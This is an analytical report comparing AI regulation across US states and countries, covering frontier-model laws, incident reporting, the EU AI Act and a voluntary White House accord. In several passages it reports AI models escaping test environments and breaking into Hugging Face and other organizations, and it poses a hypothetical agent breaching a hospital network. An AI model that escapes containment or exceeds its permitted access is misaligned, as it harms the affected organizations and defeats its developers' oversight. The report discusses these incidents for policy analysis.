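PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as an improvement on the old one, and the dates partly support that reading. In its own complaint, xAI (2026) says that Polis, Weiser and four other Colorado politicians asked the legislature in May 2025, seven months before Trump's executive order, to delay the law until January 2027. The governor's working group published a proposal for a much narrower law on March 17, 2026, three weeks before xAI sued. The court's freeze also had little effect on the state at first, because Weiser had no plans to enforce the law until the rules were final, according to Mondaq's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*.

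There is also good evidence that Colorado acted under pressure. The National Law Review attributed the rewrite partly to the Trump administration, whose executive order had singled out Colorado's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine also cites extensive pushback from industry. Although the legislature had twice failed to agree on amendments in 2025, it passed the replacement by an overwhelming majority about five weeks after the lawsuit. But a lawsuit doesn't always make a state retreat. When xAI sued California over its law on training data, a federal court refused to block the law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes that case as pending on appeal.

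The most likely explanation combines the two readings: Colorado's leaders already wanted a narrower law, and outside pressure helped them pass one. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 law "never implemented", so the experiment was not completed. Lawmakers had to rely on forecasts and objections, without knowing whether the law's impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost. The rewrite does show that a state can change a law faster than Congress usually can, which is valuable even without evidence from enforcement. Other states couldn't learn from Colorado whether a broad discrimination law works, though they may have learned that such a law is politically hard to keep.

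A better experiment may start in January 2027, when California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's law take effect on the same day. Suppose software ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reviews all the relevant information before deciding. The recruiter understands the ranking and can overrule it. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules don't cover the software, because it doesn't replace the recruiter's judgment. Colorado's law does cover it if the ranking affects who gets the job. Colorado's law also applies to organizations of any size, while California's rules leave out most small companies.

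Researchers could compare how applicants fare in the two states, but Colorado made this harder when it dropped the reports to the attorney general. Colorado's final rules could still change how much the laws differ in practice. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on the Chamber's behalf for at least twelve months before duties begin, while EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

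### Three frontier laws built on one model

State laws on frontier models have converged much more. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later.

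New York then brought its law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the RAISE Act's duties were broad and not specific enough, so she agreed with the legislature to amend it before signing it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, signed in March 2026, align the act with SB 53. Illinois used the same template for SB 315, which it enacted in July.

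| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
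| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Equivalence clause | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

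The definitions of catastrophic risk match in detail. Each covers harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

Descriptions of the RAISE Act disagree about whether it requires an audit. The text of S.8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not require an audit. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The disagreement probably comes from earlier drafts, which included an audit requirement that the final act omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

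### Following the strictest term

A large developer can obey all three laws at once, and most of the work for one counts toward the others. It can publish one safety framework covering the topics that the laws list, report every incident to all three states within 72 hours, and hire an auditor each year to satisfy Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. None of these steps breaks another state's law. New York and Illinois also allow a developer to redact its published documents where another state's law requires it, which removes one possible source of conflict.

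Some burdens of divergence remain. Developers report to a different office in each state, and they must renew a disclosure statement every year in Illinois but every two years in New York. A developer that reported an incident to none of the three states could also owe up to $1 million in each for a first violation, or $3 million in total.

Equivalence clauses could reduce this duplication without preemption. They let a company satisfy a state law by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. But New York accepts only reporting standards equivalent to or stricter than its own, so a 15-day federal deadline probably wouldn't qualify. Developers that use the clause must also still send New York copies of their reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further and accepts a federal standard only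 if it also requires independent audits.

Law firms describe the three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The patchwork view rests on what later laws could require or forbid. A company that follows the strictest terms has to meet every duty that any state adds, and no state can remove another's. Illinois added annual audits and a requirement to publish machine-readable risk summaries. A fourth state could add a different kind of audit, and a later law could forbid something that another requires.

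So far this ratchet has moved slowly. New York weakened its law to match California's, and when Connecticut legislated on frontier models in 2026, it copied only the whistleblower protection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had sought Illinois's audit requirement in the two earlier laws without success. Mills reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend safety plans that may include outside evaluators. Mills misdescribes Colorado's new law, so the claim about Newsom's order needs confirmation. If it is right, the audit requirement may be spreading before Illinois has tried it.

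It will be hard to learn much from comparing the three states. A developer that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois offers the same audited model in New York and California, so no state can serve as a control group. The Illinois audits can still show whether auditing is practical, how much it costs and whether it finds serious problems. New York must publish anonymized information about reported incidents every year from 2028, and Illinois from 2029, along with any recommended changes to the law. These publications may contain little, because most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A year with no reported incidents would be weak evidence that the laws had made anyone safer.

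### How far states copy one another

States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy reported in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average per enacting state rose from about 3.1 laws to about 3.8. Ten of the 21 states without a new law, including California, were still in session.

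Companion chatbots were the most active subject of state legislation. States considered more than 100 bills and enacted 14, in eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Most of the 14 build on California's SB 243 and a similar New York law, both passed in 2025. This overlap suggests that complying with the basic duties on disclosure and self-harm costs relatively little in each additional state.

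The chatbot laws still differ in how they protect children. Republican-backed bills more often include strong age verification and parental oversight. Colorado, which Democrats control, requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and give minors privacy tools, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A company could apply the strictest age check everywhere, but adults in other states would then have to prove their age because of a law their own legislatures did not pass.

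The copying is also weak evidence that states learn from results. Legislatures were adapting the California and New York chatbot laws within about a year of their passage, before anyone could have measured much of their effect. They were probably responding to the same public concern and saving themselves the work of drafting. Copying reduces the burden of divergent rules, but it also leaves fewer of them to compare.

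Federal pressure may have further narrowed the range of state laws. Babwah Brennen finds that states concentrated in 2026 on child safety, data centers and consumer protection, and notes that Trump's executive order had listed the first two as areas federal law should leave to states. Both topics would probably have attracted attention anyway. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration had attacked, nearly disappeared.

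It is harder to show that pressure caused fewer states to legislate. If the threat to withhold broadband money had worked, the states that passed no AI law should be the ones with the most to lose. In July they did have more BEAD funding at stake, an average of $920.9 million against $742.2 million for the states that had legislated. But adding California alone to the states with new laws reverses the gap, to $779.6 million against $873.7 million. Party control also explains little. By July, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control.

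## Differences between countries' AI rules

Congress could replace the state laws with one federal law, but no legislature can do the same for the United States, China and Japan. Differences between countries shrink only when governments copy one another, sign treaties, adopt shared technical standards or accept one another's compliance checks. The European Union comes closest to an exception, because its 27 members share a legislature and its AI Act applies in all of them. National authorities could still apply the act differently, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July, says that they should avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

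### Five kinds of regime

| Regime | Whom it binds | Does it reach foreign companies? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI systems, and developers of general-purpose models | Yes, if they place AI on the EU market | Rules for general-purpose models enforceable since August 2; most high-risk rules delayed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or build it into their services | Yes, if they affect Korean users; large ones must appoint a local agent | In force since January 22; the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year |
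| Japan's AI promotion law | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | No express clause | Fully in force since September 2025; no penalties |
| China's rules on algorithms, generative AI and labeling | Companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China | Yes, and the authorities can block foreign services | In force, in stages since 2022 |
| White House accord | The six American companies that signed it | No | Voluntary; outside auditors due by December 31 |

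The EU regulates by level of risk. High-risk systems, such as hiring software, will need risk management, documentation, human oversight and a compliance check before sale. Developers of general-purpose models must already document them, summarize their training data publicly and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet these extra duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

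EU legislators agreed on May 7, 2026 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* reported. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

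South Korea's law resembles the EU's but has much weaker penalties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. For "high-impact" systems, in areas such as medical care, hiring and loans, companies must also manage risks and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's law mainly requires the government to promote AI. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with official policy, and the government can investigate harms and give advice, but it can't fine a company for ignoring that advice.

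China has separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labeling of AI-generated content (2025), but no general AI law. Unlike the other regimes, these rules control political content. Generative services must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

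AI companies' commitments to the US federal government are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". An earlier voluntary arrangement lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, according to a person familiar with the arrangement,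 nobody had clearly defined which models it covers.

### One model, two thresholds

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it in Europe and the United States. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk. The company therefore has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to show why.

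The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply to the same model, because its training compute is 30 percent of their threshold of 10^26 operations. South Korea uses the same threshold for its safety duties. California counts later fine-tuning toward the total, so the company would cross the threshold there if it used more than 7 × 10^25 further operations to improve the model.

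The European and American thresholds differ but do not conflict. If only the European rule covers a company's model, the company can comply and sell the same model everywhere. A federal ceiling on American frontier laws would save the company nothing on that model, because none of those laws cover it. Americans may still benefit from the European rule, because changes that make the model safer in Europe probably stay in the American version. But American officials have no right to see the test results that the company sends to European regulators.

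### One incident, up to four reports

Suppose an agent built on this model breaks into a German hospital's network and exposes patient records. The AI Act requires the developer to report a serious incident "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity, and requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

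Other EU laws add reports of their own:

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 5 days under the code |
| The provider of a high-risk system, if the agent was part of one | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 if someone died; 2 if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure |
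| The hospital, under the GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| The hospital, under the EU's cybersecurity directive | National cybersecurity authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |

It is unclear how far the reporting duty for high-risk systems applies yet. White & Case say the delay covers only Chapter III of the act, and the duty is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the test for which systems are high-risk.

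SB 53 would not require a report to California in this example, so most of the duplication comes from overlapping laws inside the EU. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova studied similar overlap between US federal agencies. The European Commission has proposed a single portal for several of these reports, but the proposal is not yet law.

Real incidents have exposed a more basic disagreement among developers and lawyers over what a developer must report at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. The duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was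 an unreleased research model, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. OpenAI also filed a report on the wiki hijacking, although nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. It did not file one on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

### One safety framework or several?

A developer could write one safety framework for every regime, since the EU code and the American frontier laws call for much the same information about how the company identifies severe risks, when it treats them as unacceptable, and who is responsible. Anthropic has more than one document, but they separate legal commitments from voluntary ones rather than covering different countries. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law while keeping its older, voluntary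 Responsible Scaling Policy.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers write a separate framework for the EU. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the EU code requires them to give theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only where this helps to reduce risk. Two frameworks may also share most of their text, so the number of frameworks is a poor measure of how much extra work a company did.

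### Does divergence between countries do harm?

Critics of divergence make four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Duplicated work.** A developer covered by both EU and California rules has to send the AI Office a report on each new model and publish a transparency report in California. Much of the testing behind the two reports can be the same. The best official evidence of duplication again comes from within the EU, where the July amendment lets the Commission exempt products from parts of the AI Act if other EU laws already regulate them to the same standard.

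**Late or withheld releases.** Meta's license for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, denied people and companies based in the EU the rights to the versions that process images. This is a clear case of a company withholding a model from a region because of that region's rules. But it is weak evidence about the AI Act, because Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time concerned data protection law and the use of people's posts for training.

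The clearest example of a company moving to a place with more lenient rules comes from within the United States. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which didn't require one, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian there. Moving between countries is harder, and it achieves less under laws like the EU's AI Act, which applies to products sold in the EU even if the developer is based elsewhere.

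The EU's delay of some of its AI rules is the most obvious possible example of a government weakening rules to compete, because European leaders had worried for years about falling behind the United States and China. Competition probably helped to create the political will for a simpler law, but it doesn't explain the details well. The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier burden on companies than expected. These reasons are plausible, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. The law also banned "nudifier" applications and gave the AI Office wider powers. If competition with American and Chinese developers had been the main motive, legislators would more naturally have delayed the rules for general-purpose models, but they left those in place.

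### China's single framework

China's national AI rules are demanding, but having a single set spares companies most of the burden of divergent rules. Supporters of preemption often argue that this gives Chinese companies an advantage over American companies, which they say face fifty sets. Before a company launches a chatbot for the Chinese public, it normally has to test the model, file the results through the regulator's provincial office and wait for approval. None of the American frontier laws requires approval before release. Under the technical standard China published for these tests in 2024, a model is expected to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

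In the cost model given earlier, d is close to zero in China but c is high. If Chinese developers are doing well under these rules, that suggests companies can cope with strict regulation if it is uniform. This would support a strict federal ceiling about as well as a light one, but not a moratorium with no federal rule.

China's generative AI rules give Chinese developers one advantage by exempting models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and test a powerful model without going through the approval process. But American state laws don't regulate most research either, and a Chinese company that sells in California must follow the same California laws as an American one.

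### The Brussels effect

Others argue that companies partly offset the divergence between countries by following the strictest large market's rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". It happens only when the market is too valuable to leave and making regional versions of the product is expensive. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

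AI fits these conditions only in part. As with state laws, safety measures built into a model tend to apply wherever the model is used, while labels, notices and reports are easy to limit to one place. A developer can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta has done through its license. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter could shape expectations worldwide. South Korea's high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one, though Japan chose a very different kind of law. It is too early to say that the effect is strong for AI, particularly because the EU has delayed the rules that other countries were most likely to copy.

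The effect of the EU's AI law depends heavily on whether the EU enforces it. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. The investigations could open in December or January. The law exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing.

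These cases also bear on the argument that several regulators catch what one misses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for stronger duties to share information. After the breach, the AI Office could legally demand answers from OpenAI, while the White House obtained a voluntary accord, so a second regulator with different powers was useful. But Hugging Face detected the breach, not either regulator, and OpenAI then disclosed its own part.

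### Recognizing one another's checks

Countries can reduce duplicated work through mutual recognition, in which each government keeps its own law but accepts the other's inspection as proof of compliance. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows a testing body outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if its country has an agreement with the EU. The equivalence clauses in New York's and Illinois's laws are narrower. They accept only federal standards, so a report to the EU's AI Office can't replace one to New York.

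Countries can agree on shared standards more easily than on mutual recognition. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on high-risk systems, said it seeks to align its incident reporting with a common framework from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. If governments ask for the same facts in the same format, a developer can reuse its report even where deadlines differ. Treaties have so far done less to align detailed rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU and the United States signed in 2024, commits governments to broad principles on human rights and democracy but lets each decide how to apply them to private companies.

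Recognition also requires the other country to have an adequate check. The accord's outside auditors might eventually provide one. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are due to hire them by December 31 but to set standards for their controls only in January. Until those standards exist, a European regulator can't judge whether an American audit covers the same risks as its own rules.
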